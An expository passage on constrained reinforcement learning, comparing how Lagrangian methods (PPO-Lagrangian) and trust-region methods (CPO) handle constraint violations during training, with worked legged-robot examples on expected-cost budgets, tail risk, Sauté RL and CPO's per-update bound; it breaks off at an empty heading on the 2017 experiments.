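# Constraint violations during training in Lagrangian and trust-region constrained policy optimization

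## Constrained reinforcement learning and what counts as a violation

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and learns by trial and error to earn more. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which represents harm or danger. The agent aims to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the cost under a limit. Robots are the usual motivating example, though Ray, Achiam and Amodei also mention power grids, recommender systems and programs that answer medical questions in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

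The limit normally describes how the agent should behave by the end of training. Before then, the agent has to try things, and some of what it tries will break the limit. How often this happens, and whether a physical robot could survive it, depends first on what counts as a "violation", a word the literature uses for several different events.

The example here is a legged robot learning to run. At every time step, it reads its joint angles and velocities and sends commands to its motors. Its reward is its forward speed. Its cost is 1 on any step at which it falls and 0 otherwise. An episode lasts 1,000 steps. After a fall, someone sets the robot back on its feet and the episode continues, so one episode can contain several falls.

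### Basic terms

A policy is the rule by which the agent picks its actions. In deep reinforcement learning it is a neural network with parameters θ, and π(a|s) is the probability that it picks action a in state s. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, usually discounted so that a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead is multiplied by about 0.37. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of a tutorial, justifies discounting both intuitively (cash now is better than cash later) and mathematically (an infinite sum of rewards may not converge without it). The expected return, J(π), is the average return over all the episodes that policy π might produce.

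The value function V(s) gives the expected return from state s onward under the current policy. The action-value function Q(s, a) gives the expected return when the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. Their difference, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is the advantage. If the robot can expect a return of 50 from its present stance, and 53 if it takes a long stride next, that stride has an advantage of 3. The exact functions are unknown, so the algorithm learns approximations from data. The policy is usually called the actor, and the learned value or advantage function the critic (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). The same definitions apply when cost replaces reward. J_C(π) is the expected total cost, and a cost critic is a learned function that predicts future cost, here future falls, from a state or from a state and an action.

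A Markov decision process consists of the states, the actions, the reward, the starting distribution and the probabilities of moving from one state to another, which depend only on the current state and action. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds one or more costs with a limit on each. With a single cost the problem reads:

maximize J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

The limit d is the cost budget. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) discounts the cost in the same way as the reward. Ray and colleagues leave out the discount in their experiments, which makes the budget easier to interpret because d = 2 then means an average of at most two falls per episode.

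A designer could instead subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each fall. Ray and colleagues object that nobody can determine before training which penalty will produce the safety they want. The agent learns to run and fall if the penalty is too small, and may learn nothing if it is too large, because it can avoid falls by standing still. Even a penalty that eventually leads to a safe policy does not address safety during training.

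### How a policy improves

Both main families of constrained methods build on the policy gradient. The agent runs its current policy for a batch of steps, the critic helps estimate an advantage Â for each action, and the algorithm moves θ along the average of ∇ log π(a|s) · Â. This makes actions more probable if they turned out better than usual and less probable if they turned out worse.

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) keeps each policy update small because the estimated improvement is based on states the old policy visited, so it holds only for policies close to the old one. The paper's algorithm, TRPO, maximizes the estimated improvement while keeping the average KL divergence between the old and new policies within a limit δ. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and the trust region is the set of policies within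 that limit.

PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed as a simpler substitute, works through the ratio r of an action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. It maximizes the average of

min( r·Â, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·Â )

where the clip function holds r between its two bounds and ε is typically 0.2. For an action with a positive advantage, the objective stops growing once r passes 1.2. For an action with a negative advantage, it stops growing once r drops below 0.8. On seven simulated robot tasks the clipped version reached an average score of 0.82, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1. Without clipping or any other penalty the average was −0.39, because on one of the tasks training left the robot much worse than random. PPO and TRPO in this plain form contain no term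 for cost. They limit how far the policy moves in one update, and a robot can move by small steps into a gait that falls constantly.

PPO and TRPO are also on-policy algorithms, so each update learns only from data that the current policy has just gathered. Off-policy algorithms, which according to Murphy include soft actor-critic, also learn from data that earlier policies gathered. OpenAI's *Algorithms*, another page of the same tutorial, describes a trade-off between sample efficiency and stability. On-policy methods optimize performance directly but need new data for each update. Off-policy methods reuse old data very efficiently, but a critic that fits the data well does not guarantee a good policy. The legged robot falls while gathering new data, so the choice between on-policy and off-policy methods affects the number of violations even before anyone adds a constraint.

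### Two ways to add the constraint

A Lagrangian method folds the constraint into the objective. The policy update maximizes J(π) − λ·J_C(π), where the Lagrange multiplier λ acts as the price of one fall in units of reward. After each batch the algorithm compares the measured cost with the budget and adjusts the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C − d))

Here α is a step size, and PPO with a multiplier updated this way is called PPO-Lagrangian. Suppose that d = 2, α = 0.05 and λ starts at 0, the starting value that Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) use in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. An early policy that falls 12 times per episode raises λ to 0.5 after one update, and to 1.0 after two if the rate of falls stays the same. Once the robot averages one fall per episode, λ drops by 0.05 per update. While λ is 0, falls carry no penalty, and λ rises only after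 a policy has exceeded the budget. This delay can also make the cost and the multiplier oscillate. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) still find this problem in current versions.

Trust-region methods apply the constraint within each update. CPO, which Achiam and colleagues introduced, searches the trust region for the policy with the largest estimated gain in reward among those whose estimated cost is at most d. It computes a new multiplier at every update instead of adjusting one gradually. However, it estimates the cost from the old policy's data, and *ProSh* (2025) notes that the accuracy of the resulting safety bound depends heavily on the size of the trust region.

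The category names can mislead because they overlap. TRPO-Lagrangian, as *SafeOR-Gym* (2025) describes it, takes its policy step within a trust region but handles cost with a multiplier that it updates after each batch, so it belongs with the Lagrangian methods. *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (2026) still uses these two categories to present the field's background.

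### Three events that go by the name of violation

An unsafe step is a single time step with a positive cost, such as one in which the robot falls. An over-budget episode is one whose total cost exceeds the budget d. An over-budget policy is one whose expected total cost exceeds the budget, J_C(π) > d, whatever happens in any one episode. Only an over-budget policy breaks the constraint of the CMDP. A transient violation consists of an over-budget policy that arises during training, before convergence, and the unsafe steps it causes.

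Three imaginary policies for the legged robot, with a budget of two falls per episode, show how far these events can come apart.

| Policy | Falls | J_C | Episodes with a fall | Episodes over budget | Policy over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in every episode | 1 | all | none | no |
| B | 10 in one episode out of ten, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | no |
| C | 30 in one episode out of ten, otherwise 0 | 3 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | yes |

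Policy A falls in every episode but never exceeds the budget. Policy B occasionally produces an episode with five times the permitted number of falls, but still satisfies the CMDP constraint by a wide margin. Policy C violates the constraint, although nine out of ten of its episodes contain no falls. An engineer who watched only five episodes of Policy C would probably see no falls, since the chance of five clean episodes is 0.9^5, or 59 percent. Violations at the step, episode and policy levels are still logically linked, because an episode can exceed the budget only if it contains unsafe steps, and a policy can exceed it only if some of its possible episodes do.

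Ray and colleagues mention formulations that address the other events. Chance constraints cap the probability that an episode's total cost reaches some threshold, so they would be relevant to policy B. Other constraints cap the expected cost separately in every state, which is closer to a rule about single steps. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO in their standard forms use neither and constrain J_C instead.

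### Adding up violations over a training run

A training run produces hundreds or thousands of policies, so comparing two runs requires a single figure for each. Ray and colleagues propose the cost rate, which is the total cost incurred during training divided by the number of environment steps. Stooke and colleagues sum the positive excesses, max(0, J_C(π_k) − d), over the successive policies π_k. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, define the same kind of sum over episodes, with a different policy in each.

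A run's cost rate can match the budget even when its summed excess is above zero. Suppose training passes through only four policies, the robot runs each for ten 1,000-step episodes, and the policies average 5, 0, 1 and 2 falls per episode. The robot falls 80 times in 40,000 steps, a cost rate of 0.002. That is two falls per episode, exactly the budget, but the summed excess is 3, all from the first policy. A steadier run whose four policies average 2 falls each has the same 80 falls and the same cost rate, but its summed excess is 0.

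Ray and colleagues acknowledge that their choice is debatable, but argue that equal total costs usually mean equal risk, so a fall within the budget should count as much as a fall beyond it. They also acknowledge that a run with large swings in cost can have the same rate as a steady one, and that a much longer run can average away a bad start. The effect of run length seems the more serious problem for a physical robot, because damage accumulates with the number of falls. A cost rate is therefore of little use for judging risk to hardware unless the number of steps is reported with it. A rate of 0.002 means 80 falls in 40,000 steps, but 2,000 falls in the million steps that Schulman and colleagues gave PPO on each of their seven simulated tasks.

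Some theoretical work uses a weaker total, the sum of J_C(π_k) − d with the negative terms left in. For the run with 5, 0, 1 and 2 falls, this gives 3 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 0, even though the 5 falls exceeded the limit. Efroni and colleagues call this effect "error cancellations". In *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023) do not accept this kind of behaviour as safe in practice. The legged robot example supports their view, since an episode without falls does not repair a leg broken in an earlier one.

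### Simulators and hardware

In a simulator, a fall wastes only a little computing time, because the program can reset the robot undamaged and continue training. One variant of TRPO even depends on returning the system to particular states at will, which Schulman and colleagues note is typically possible only in simulation. Ray and colleagues hold that dangerous exploration is usually not a concern when all training takes place in a simulator. The only violations that can then hurt anyone are those of the policy eventually used outside the simulator.

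When training runs on hardware, every unsafe step happens in the physical world. Stooke and colleagues point to wear and tear on a robot's components and its surroundings. Achiam and colleagues give the example of an industrial arm that could damage itself or the plant, or injure nearby workers, while learning to assemble a new product. The designer of such a system has to consider every policy produced during training, including the early ones that nobody would deploy.

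A better algorithm alone cannot eliminate violations during training. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) explains that an agent that starts without knowing the costs or the environment's dynamics cannot know that an action is unsafe until it has tried it at least once. Avoiding that first trial requires a further assumption. Efroni and colleagues cite a method by Zheng and Ratliff that keeps every policy within its constraints with high probability, provided that the transition probabilities are known and the first policy is already safe. A randomly initialized network may well fail to meet the second condition, a difficulty that Stooke and colleagues raise about other methods that need a safe starting point.

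## What a limit on expected cost allows a robot to do

Even if an algorithm never produced an over-budget policy, including at the start of training, the robot could still take many unsafe steps, because the budget permits them.

### The arithmetic of a common budget

Ray and colleagues set d = 25 in all their constrained experiments, with episodes of 1,000 steps, which gives a cost rate of 0.025 per step. Their simulated point and car robots trained for 10 million steps, so a run could contain 250,000 unsafe steps and still count as compliant on average. Their four-legged robot trained for 100 million steps, which raises the figure to 2.5 million. More recently, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) used the same limit and episode length for every task in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*.

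A physical robot that sends 50 commands per second takes about 56 hours to complete 10 million steps. The 250,000 unsafe steps add up to 83 minutes, or one unsafe step every 0.8 seconds on average. At 10 commands per second, the run takes 278 hours, and unsafe steps take up almost seven of them.

These steps can all belong to a single accident. A hazard in Ray and colleagues' simulator is a circle on the floor, and the robot incurs a cost of 1 for each step it spends inside. At 50 commands per second, a robot that takes half a second to cross one circle reaches the limit of 25 for a 20-second episode. For the legged robot of the previous section, which incurs a cost of 1 per fall, the same limit would allow 25 falls per episode. The physical meaning of the limit therefore depends on what the designer counts as one unit of cost.

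### Equal means, different episodes

A policy with 25 unsafe steps in every 1,000-step episode has an expected cost of 25. So does a policy that is safe in 97.5 percent of episodes and unsafe at every step of the rest. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a non-negative cost reaches k is at most its mean divided by k, so a budget of d = 25 allows at most 2.5 percent of episodes, or one in 40, to be unsafe at every step.

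A Lagrangian method does not favour the first policy. Tetteh and Fleming point out that the multiplier update depends only on J_C − d, so two policies with the same mean cost produce the same update, however their episodes differ. The optimal policy can even concentrate harm in some episodes. According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), an optimal constrained policy may randomize between a few deterministic ones to meet the limit exactly. Suppose a robot has only two gaits, a fast one that earns a reward of 100 per episode with ten falls, and a careful one that earns 50 with none. If the limit is an average of two falls per episode, the robot does best by using the fast gait in a fifth of its episodes. It then earns 60 on average, and every fall occurs in that fifth.

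Averaging over starting conditions has a similar effect even when the policy is deterministic. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) used CPO and a Lagrangian version of TRPO to train policies to balance a simulated double pendulum. The resulting policies favoured the task from some starting states and safety from others, and met the constraint only on average. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) also objects to any constraint that averages over starting states, because such a constraint does not specify which of those states are safe.

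Tetteh and Fleming measured the gap between mean and tail costs in trained policies. They ran each final policy for 100 episodes and averaged the costs of the ten worst. On a navigation task called PointGoal1, CPO's mean cost was 19, within the budget of 25, but its ten worst episodes averaged 139. Across five algorithms and three navigation tasks, the ten worst episodes averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of those policies also exceeded the budget on average, so only the CPO result shows a policy that met the budget on average but far exceeded it in its worst episodes.

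A concentrated cost is also hard to measure during training. Ray and colleagues updated their point and car policies after batches of 30,000 steps, or 30 episodes. If 2.5 percent of episodes are unsafe at every step, 47 percent of batches contain no unsafe episodes and have a measured cost of zero. A batch with one unsafe episode has a measured cost of 33. The policy therefore appears either perfectly safe or over the limit, although its true expected cost is exactly 25.

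### Late costs and the discount factor

When an algorithm discounts cost, as CPO does in its original formulation, late unsafe steps barely count towards the budget. With γ = 0.99, an unsafe step at step 500 has a weight of 0.99^500, or about 0.007. A robot that was unsafe at every step in the second half of a 1,000-step episode would have a discounted cost of only 0.65.

A designer might convert the budget of 25 into a discounted budget by assuming that unsafe steps are spread evenly over the episode, which gives about 0.025 × 100 = 2.5. However, a policy that is safe for the first 367 steps and unsafe for the remaining 633 would have the same discounted cost as one with 25 evenly spaced unsafe steps, so it would also meet this budget.

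An algorithm can still use discounting when its budget is undiscounted. The implementations that Tetteh and Fleming tested train their value functions on discounted targets, even though the evaluation uses undiscounted totals. A cost critic trained this way gives little weight to harm several hundred steps ahead.

Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, worked out how small a budget must be to keep a robot safe for a whole episode with probability at least 1 − δ. Without discounting, keeping the expected number of unsafe steps at or below δ is enough. With discounting, guaranteeing safety up to step T requires a discounted total of at most δγ^T. For a 95 percent chance of staying safe over 500 steps with γ = 0.99, discounting lowers the budget from 0.05 to about 0.0003. Protecting the robot late in the episode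 therefore requires a budget that is extremely strict about the early steps.

### Turning a hardware tolerance into a budget

Suppose a legged robot can fall five times in 500 episodes before it needs a new leg. If each episode ends at the first fall, this tolerance corresponds to d = 0.01, which is 2,500 times smaller than the benchmark's limit of 25.

Even this budget does not guarantee that the robot stays within the tolerance. If each of the 500 episodes has an independent 1 percent chance of a fall, the robot falls five times on average, but it has a 38 percent chance of falling six times or more. To have a 95 percent chance of at most five falls, the laboratory would need to lower the expected number to about 2.6, or d ≈ 0.005. The run also has to stop at 500 episodes, because at a 1 percent rate the robot would fall 100 times on average in the 10,000 episodes of a 10-million-step run.

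Checking that a policy stays within the budget also takes many episodes. A policy with a 1 percent fall probability gets through n episodes without falling with probability 0.99^n, which drops below 5 percent at n = 299. Concluding with 95 percent confidence that the fall probability is below 1 percent therefore takes about 300 episodes without a fall, or 100 minutes at 20 seconds per episode, not counting resets. Even a policy with a 0.1 percent fall probability would fail this test about a quarter of the time.

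The result holds only for the tested policy, which the next update replaces. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines safety during learning as keeping every policy selected for execution within the expected-cost budget, and notes that experiments can only estimate this from finitely many episodes. With batches of 30 episodes, a run of 10,000 episodes produces about 333 policies. Testing each on 299 episodes would take almost 100,000 episodes, about ten times as many as the training. Direct testing is therefore practical for certifying a final policy, but hardly for certifying every policy produced during training.

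An average budget suits gearbox wear and electricity bills, which add up over many sessions, so a light session can offset a heavy one. It suits heat only when the average covers a short period. Average power over a few minutes may predict a motor's temperature well, but an average over a week of training does not, because the motor can burn out on the first day.

A cumulative limit differs from an average limit. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car whose energy use must stay below the available charge until it reaches a charging station. It makes sense to limit the total energy used on each trip rather than the average across trips, because charge left over from one trip does not help a car that runs out on another. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise treats battery reserve as a constraint over a mission and collision avoidance as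 a constraint in each state.

A limit on average cost is least suitable for breakage and contact with people. A robot that breaks a leg may have no later episodes to average over. Ray and colleagues themselves write that robots interacting with people "should never cause injury" while exploring, which rules out any positive budget for injuries. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that a policy can satisfy its budget in expectation and still take isolated unsafe actions.

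### Stricter constraints

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) distinguishes seven common ways to write a safety constraint. Some limit an average and others limit a probability, either over a whole episode or at each step. The table applies several of the main types, along with a limit on tail risk, to the two policies with an expected cost of 25. C is the undiscounted total cost of one episode.

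| Constraint | Condition | 25 unsafe steps in every episode | 1,000 unsafe steps in 2.5% of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected budget | mean of C ≤ 25 | allowed | allowed |
| Chance constraint on the total | P(C > 25) ≤ 1% | allowed | forbidden |
| Chance constraint on any unsafe step | P(C > 0) ≤ 5% | forbidden | allowed |
| Tail-risk constraint | mean of the worst 10% of episodes ≤ 25 | allowed | forbidden |
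| Almost-sure budget | C ≤ 25 with probability 1 | allowed | forbidden |
| Constraint on every step | no unsafe step, with probability 1 | forbidden | forbidden |

A chance constraint limits the probability that an episode is unsafe, regardless of severity. An episode with one unsafe step counts the same as one with 1,000, so the constraint in the third row allows the policy with the catastrophic episodes. This is often the right specification for collisions. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) notes that robotics requirements often set a maximum probability of collision per episode, which is not equivalent to limiting expected cumulative cost.

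However, the two are related in one direction, because the probability of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. Wachi and colleagues use this fact. An undiscounted budget of 0.01 therefore guarantees at most a 1 percent chance of any unsafe step in an episode. A budget of 25 gives no useful limit on that chance, since a probability can never exceed 1.

Tail-risk constraints take severity into account. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over a chosen worst fraction of episodes, such as the worst 10 percent. For the policy with 1,000 unsafe steps in 2.5 percent of episodes, those episodes make up a quarter of the worst tenth, so the CVaR is 250. Limiting CVaR to 25 would still allow episodes that are unsafe throughout, but only one in 400 instead of one in 40. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) explains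 that limiting CVaR is stricter than limiting the probability of exceeding the same threshold. If the worst 1 percent of episodes cost at most 25 on average, then at most 1 percent of episodes can cost more than 25.

Both kinds of constraint require data about rare episodes. Tangri and Calliess, who extend CPO to chance constraints, show that the usual estimates become unstable as the permitted probability of a violation shrinks. If an event occurs in 1 percent of episodes, about three out of four batches of 30 episodes will contain no example of it, and the rest will usually contain only one.

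A constraint on every step can limit either the expected cost or the actual cost. Requiring the expected cost at each step to be at most 0.025 rules out a policy that takes all its unsafe steps at the end of the episode, but it still permits a 2.5 percent chance of harm at each step. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines the stricter version, in which every transition between states must satisfy the cost limit. This version comes closest to what people usually mean by a safe robot, but guaranteeing it during training requires the kind of prior knowledge already mentioned, such as a model of the system or a safe first policy.

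Wachi and colleagues also find that algorithms with cumulative budgets are usually designed to be safe after convergence, while those that guarantee safety during training typically require the constraint to hold at every step with probability 1. Guaranteeing safety during training usually lowers the reward an algorithm achieves.

### Keeping the remaining budget in the state

An almost-sure budget falls between these extremes. It lets the robot incur some cost, but no episode may exceed the limit. To use such a budget well, the robot has to remember how much of it is left. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) prove this with a small example in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*. An agent can go left, which brings reward and one unit of damage, or right, which ends the episode. If the limit is three units of damage, the best policy goes left three times and then right.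 A policy that depends only on the agent's current position cannot track how many times the agent has gone left. If it chooses left with any positive probability, the agent will sometimes go left a fourth time, so the only safe policy of this kind always goes right.

Sauté RL, the method that Sootla and colleagues introduced, gives the policy this memory by adding the remaining budget to the state. In the undiscounted version, the new variable z starts at 1 and follows

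z ← z − c/d

after each step with cost c. With a budget of two falls, z is 0.5 after the first fall and 0 after the second. If the robot falls a third time, z becomes negative, and from then on a fixed penalty replaces the task reward at every step. The policy can learn to run fast while z is high and carefully when it is low. All of this happens in a wrapper around the environment, so an algorithm like PPO can run on top of it almost unchanged.

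With an infinite penalty, an optimal policy for the modified problem satisfies the original budget with probability 1, as long as some policy can avoid the penalty altogether. On hardware, such a policy may not exist. If an unlucky slip can topple the legged robot from any stance, for example, there may be no way to guarantee at most two falls. Practical versions also need a finite penalty, which makes the guarantee approximate. Sootla and colleagues used a penalty of 200 on the double pendulum and found that penalties of 10,000 or more produced additional outliers, probably for numerical reasons.

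In their tests on a simpler pendulum, they evaluated policies from five training runs on 100 episodes each. The Sauté versions of PPO, TRPO and soft actor-critic stayed within the budget in every episode, whereas CPO and the Lagrangian methods sometimes exceeded it. On navigation tasks, a few Sauté episodes also exceeded the budget. Tetteh and Fleming got a much worse result when they tried the same idea on PointGoal1. In four settings of budget and penalty, return fell towards zero as they tightened the constraint, while the worst tenth of episodes still had costs above about 130, against a budget of 25. They suggest that the hazards may lie where the robot has to go to do its task. If so, tracking the remaining budget would not help much, because the robot has few safe ways to use the information.

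Sauté RL does not solve the problem of violations during training, as Sootla and colleagues state. It penalizes the robot only after an episode has exceeded its budget, so the robot still has to exceed the budget to learn to stay within it. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) tries to reduce these violations by adjusting the starting budget during training. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) estimates which actions the remaining budget can cover and removes the others before the agent acts. It does so for offline learning, where the agent trains on stored data and does not need to explore.

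### The case for average budgets

Ray and colleagues recommend constrained reinforcement learning as the standard framework for safe exploration, with tail-risk constraints among its options. They argue that there is usually a point beyond which reducing cost further no longer makes the system meaningfully safer, and that a threshold expresses this more naturally than a penalty does. They also argue that designers can express a vast range of requirements by choosing suitable cost functions, and that a learned cost function may carry over from one task to another, since a rule such as not striking people applies whatever the robot is building.

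A limit on expected cost is also practical because expected cost has the same form as expected return, so existing critics and policy gradients for reward work for cost too. Wachi and colleagues give this as a reason for the formulation's popularity. A stricter limit on the average is sometimes enough to control the tail as well. On the two simulated locomotion tasks where Tetteh and Fleming found the most severe tails, training Lagrangian methods with a lower internal budget brought the worst tenth of episodes within budget without a collapse in return. The cost in those tasks was for exceeding a speed limit, and safe episodes with high return were common. The same approach might not work for a robot that has to cross dangerous ground.

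Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that an expected-cost limit treats rare severe events as equal to frequent mild ones, and they propose a metric based on consecutive unsafe steps instead. A designer could also keep the expected-cost limit and give severe events a higher cost. This works when damage has a price, as with a worn gearbox or a broken robot leg that the laboratory can replace. It works badly for injuries, because any finite cost combined with a positive budget implies an acceptable number of them.

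With a suitable cost function, the expected cost can also be a probability. Tangri and Calliess describe the standard construction, which replaces an episode's total cost with 1 if it exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise. The expected cost is then the probability of exceeding the limit. At a budget of zero, a limit on the average is the same as a strict limit, since a non-negative cost can have a mean of zero only if it is zero with probability 1. So the objections are strongest against large budgets like 25, and much weaker against the use of an expectation itself.

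It is hard to measure whether a policy meets a very small budget. If a legged robot has a budget of 0.01 falls per episode and its policy falls at exactly that rate, about three out of four 30-episode batches contain no falls. PPO-Lagrangian lowers λ after each batch without a fall.

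## What trust-region methods guarantee at each update

CPO estimates the cost of the next policy before the robot runs it, whereas PPO-Lagrangian adjusts its multiplier after the robot has incurred the cost. Achiam and colleagues presented CPO as the first general-purpose policy search algorithm to guarantee that every policy during training comes close to satisfying the constraint. Such a guarantee would cover the early policies that make training on hardware dangerous, provided that the violation it allows is small.

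### Predicting the cost of a policy from old data

Suppose a legged robot has run policy π for a batch of episodes, and the algorithm is about to replace it with a slightly different policy π′. The algorithm needs J_C(π′), but all its data come from π. The derivation starts from an exact identity:

J_C(π′) − J_C(π) = 1/(1 − γ) · E[A_C(s, a)], with s from d′ and a from π′

A_C(s, a), the cost advantage under the old policy π, is the number of extra discounted falls to expect if the robot takes action a in state s and then returns to π. The distribution d′ describes how often π′ visits each state, with less weight on later visits. If π′ adds 0.001 expected falls in every state and γ = 0.99, the discounted total rises by 0.001 / (1 − 0.99) = 0.1.

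The old data contain no sample from d′. CPO therefore uses the states that π visited, whose distribution is d_π, and changes only the action probabilities. This gives the surrogate cost:

L_C(π′) = J_C(π) + 1/(1 − γ) · E[A_C(s, a)], with s from d_π and a from π′

The surrogate and the true cost have the same value and gradient at π′ = π. They differ when the new policy's actions take the robot to new states. For example, leaning forward slightly more at each step may look harmless in the stances the old policy reached, but carry the robot into stances where it falls.

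Achiam and colleagues bound this error by limiting how far the two state distributions can drift apart. They measure the difference between distributions by total variation distance, D_TV, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Their result is

D_TV(d′, d_π) ≤ γ/(1 − γ) · (average D_TV between π′ and π)

The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears because a different action at one step can affect every later state. If ε is the largest absolute value of the new policy's average cost advantage in any state, the surrogate can underestimate the true cost by at most 2γε/(1 − γ)² times the average D_TV between the policies.

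The trust region limits KL divergence instead of D_TV, but Pinsker's inequality connects them. If the average KL divergence is at most δ, the average D_TV is at most √(δ/2). CPO also requires L_C ≤ d. Putting these pieces together gives Proposition 2 of the CPO paper:

J_C(π_next) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γ·ε/(1 − γ)²

The bound is measured from the cost limit d at every update, so the slack does not accumulate over training. It holds even if the old policy's cost exceeded d, provided that some policy in the trust region has a surrogate cost of at most d.

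### How large the slack is

With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the slack is about 1,400ε. The discounted total of a binary cost is at most 1/(1 − γ) = 100. With a discounted budget of 25, the bound reaches this maximum when ε is about 0.054 and gives no information for larger ε.

Such values of ε are easy to reach. Suppose that in one awkward stance the new policy raises the chance of an immediate fall from 10 to 16 percent, with no effect on later falls. The average cost advantage in that stance is 0.06, so the bound on the whole policy is at least 25 + 84 = 109, which is more than the robot would incur by falling at every step. The bound is this large even if the robot hardly ever enters that stance, because ε is a maximum over all states.

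The table shows how the slack depends on the settings when the budget is a quarter of the largest possible discounted cost.

| δ | γ | Largest discounted cost | Slack | Bound is uninformative when ε exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 10 | 13ε | 0.59 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 100 | 1,400ε | 0.054 |
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 100 | 140ε | 0.54 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 200 | 5,600ε | 0.027 |
| 0.01 | 0.999 | 1,000 | 141,000ε | 0.005 |

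The 2017 experiments used δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.995, so the bound cannot explain their success. The √δ term alone also understates how fast the slack shrinks as updates get smaller. A policy's average advantage over itself is zero, so ε usually falls too as the policies get closer. Halving the size of an update therefore tends to cut the slack by more than half.

Achiam and colleagues also derived a stricter update, which adds the worst-case error to the surrogate cost before comparing it with the budget. If the first policy is safe, every later policy is too. They did not use this update because its steps would be too small. For example, for a policy with a cost of 20, a budget of 25 and ε = 0.06, it would allow an average KL divergence of only about 0.000035, even if the surrogate cost did not change. The usual limit is 0.01, roughly 280 times larger.

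A robot that has to stay safe for hours needs γ close to 1, where the bound is weakest. *ACPO* (Agnihotri, Jain and Luo, 2024) instead bounds the average cost per step. Its slack is 2σε times the average D_TV, where ε is now defined for average costs and σ measures how slowly the robot's behaviour becomes independent of where it started. With σ = 10 and δ = 0.01, the slack is about 1.4ε, and a budget of 0.025 per step gives an informative bound up to ε ≈ 0.69. However, σ is a maximum over all policies, which is hard to know for a real robot. The proof also assumes that the robot can eventually get from any state to any other, which it cannot do after breaking a leg.

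### What CPO computes in practice

A neural network policy has too many parameters for CPO to solve its update exactly. It works with a step Δ in the parameters and four estimates from the latest batch: the reward gradient g, the gradient b of the surrogate cost, the excess c = J_C(π) − d, and the matrix H of second derivatives of the KL divergence. It then solves

maximize g·Δ subject to c + b·Δ ≤ 0 and ½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ

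The update uses a linear approximation of the cost constraint. Near the point of losing balance, the true cost may rise much faster than this approximation, so a step that meets the approximate constraint can still produce a policy that exceeds the cost limit. The quadratic approximation of the KL divergence can likewise let the policy move further than δ allows.

The solution has the form

Δ = (1/η)·H⁻¹(g − λb)

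where λ is the Lagrange multiplier on cost and η controls the length of the step. Both come from a dual problem with only two unknowns, for which Achiam and colleagues give a formula. The direction g − λb is the same trade-off that a Lagrangian method makes. Inverting H directly would be too expensive, so CPO approximates the result with the conjugate gradient method, which introduces another small error.

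A backtracking line search then shortens the step until the sampled surrogate cost and KL divergence meet their limits. This catches many errors from the linear and quadratic approximations. It cannot catch the error in the surrogate itself, because it reuses states sampled under the old policy. Measuring how the new policy changes the states the robot visits requires running it.

Sampling error is a separate problem. Tangri and Calliess point out that the bound does not account for error in estimating costs and advantages from a finite batch. If a policy has a true cost of 25 but incurs all of it in 2.5 percent of its episodes, almost half of 30-episode batches will have a measured cost of zero, so c is −25. The constraint is then so loose that CPO will usually ignore cost and take an ordinary TRPO step.

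The estimated cost gradient can also be wrong. Achiam and colleagues estimate advantages by blending observed outcomes with a critic's predictions, using a parameter between 0 and 1 to set the blend. For the ant and humanoid robots, a value of 1 for the cost advantages made the gradient far too large. This led to unsafe steps, because an overly large gradient makes a short step appear to remove more cost than it does. They settled on 0.5 after trying three values.

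An unsafe initial policy causes violations even if every estimate is exact. One update can lower the linearized cost by at most √(2δ·bᵀH⁻¹b). If the policy exceeds the cost limit by more than that, no policy in the trust region meets the constraint and Proposition 2 does not apply. CPO then takes a recovery step, which ignores reward and lowers the cost as far as the trust region allows.

Suppose one update can lower the undiscounted cost by 3 unsafe steps per episode, and a randomly initialized policy has a cost of 40 against a budget of 25. The robot has to run policies with costs of 40, 37, 34, 31 and 28 before it reaches the budget. At 30 episodes per policy, that is 5,100 unsafe steps. A larger trust region would shorten the recovery but make the surrogate less reliable.

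### The 2017 experiments

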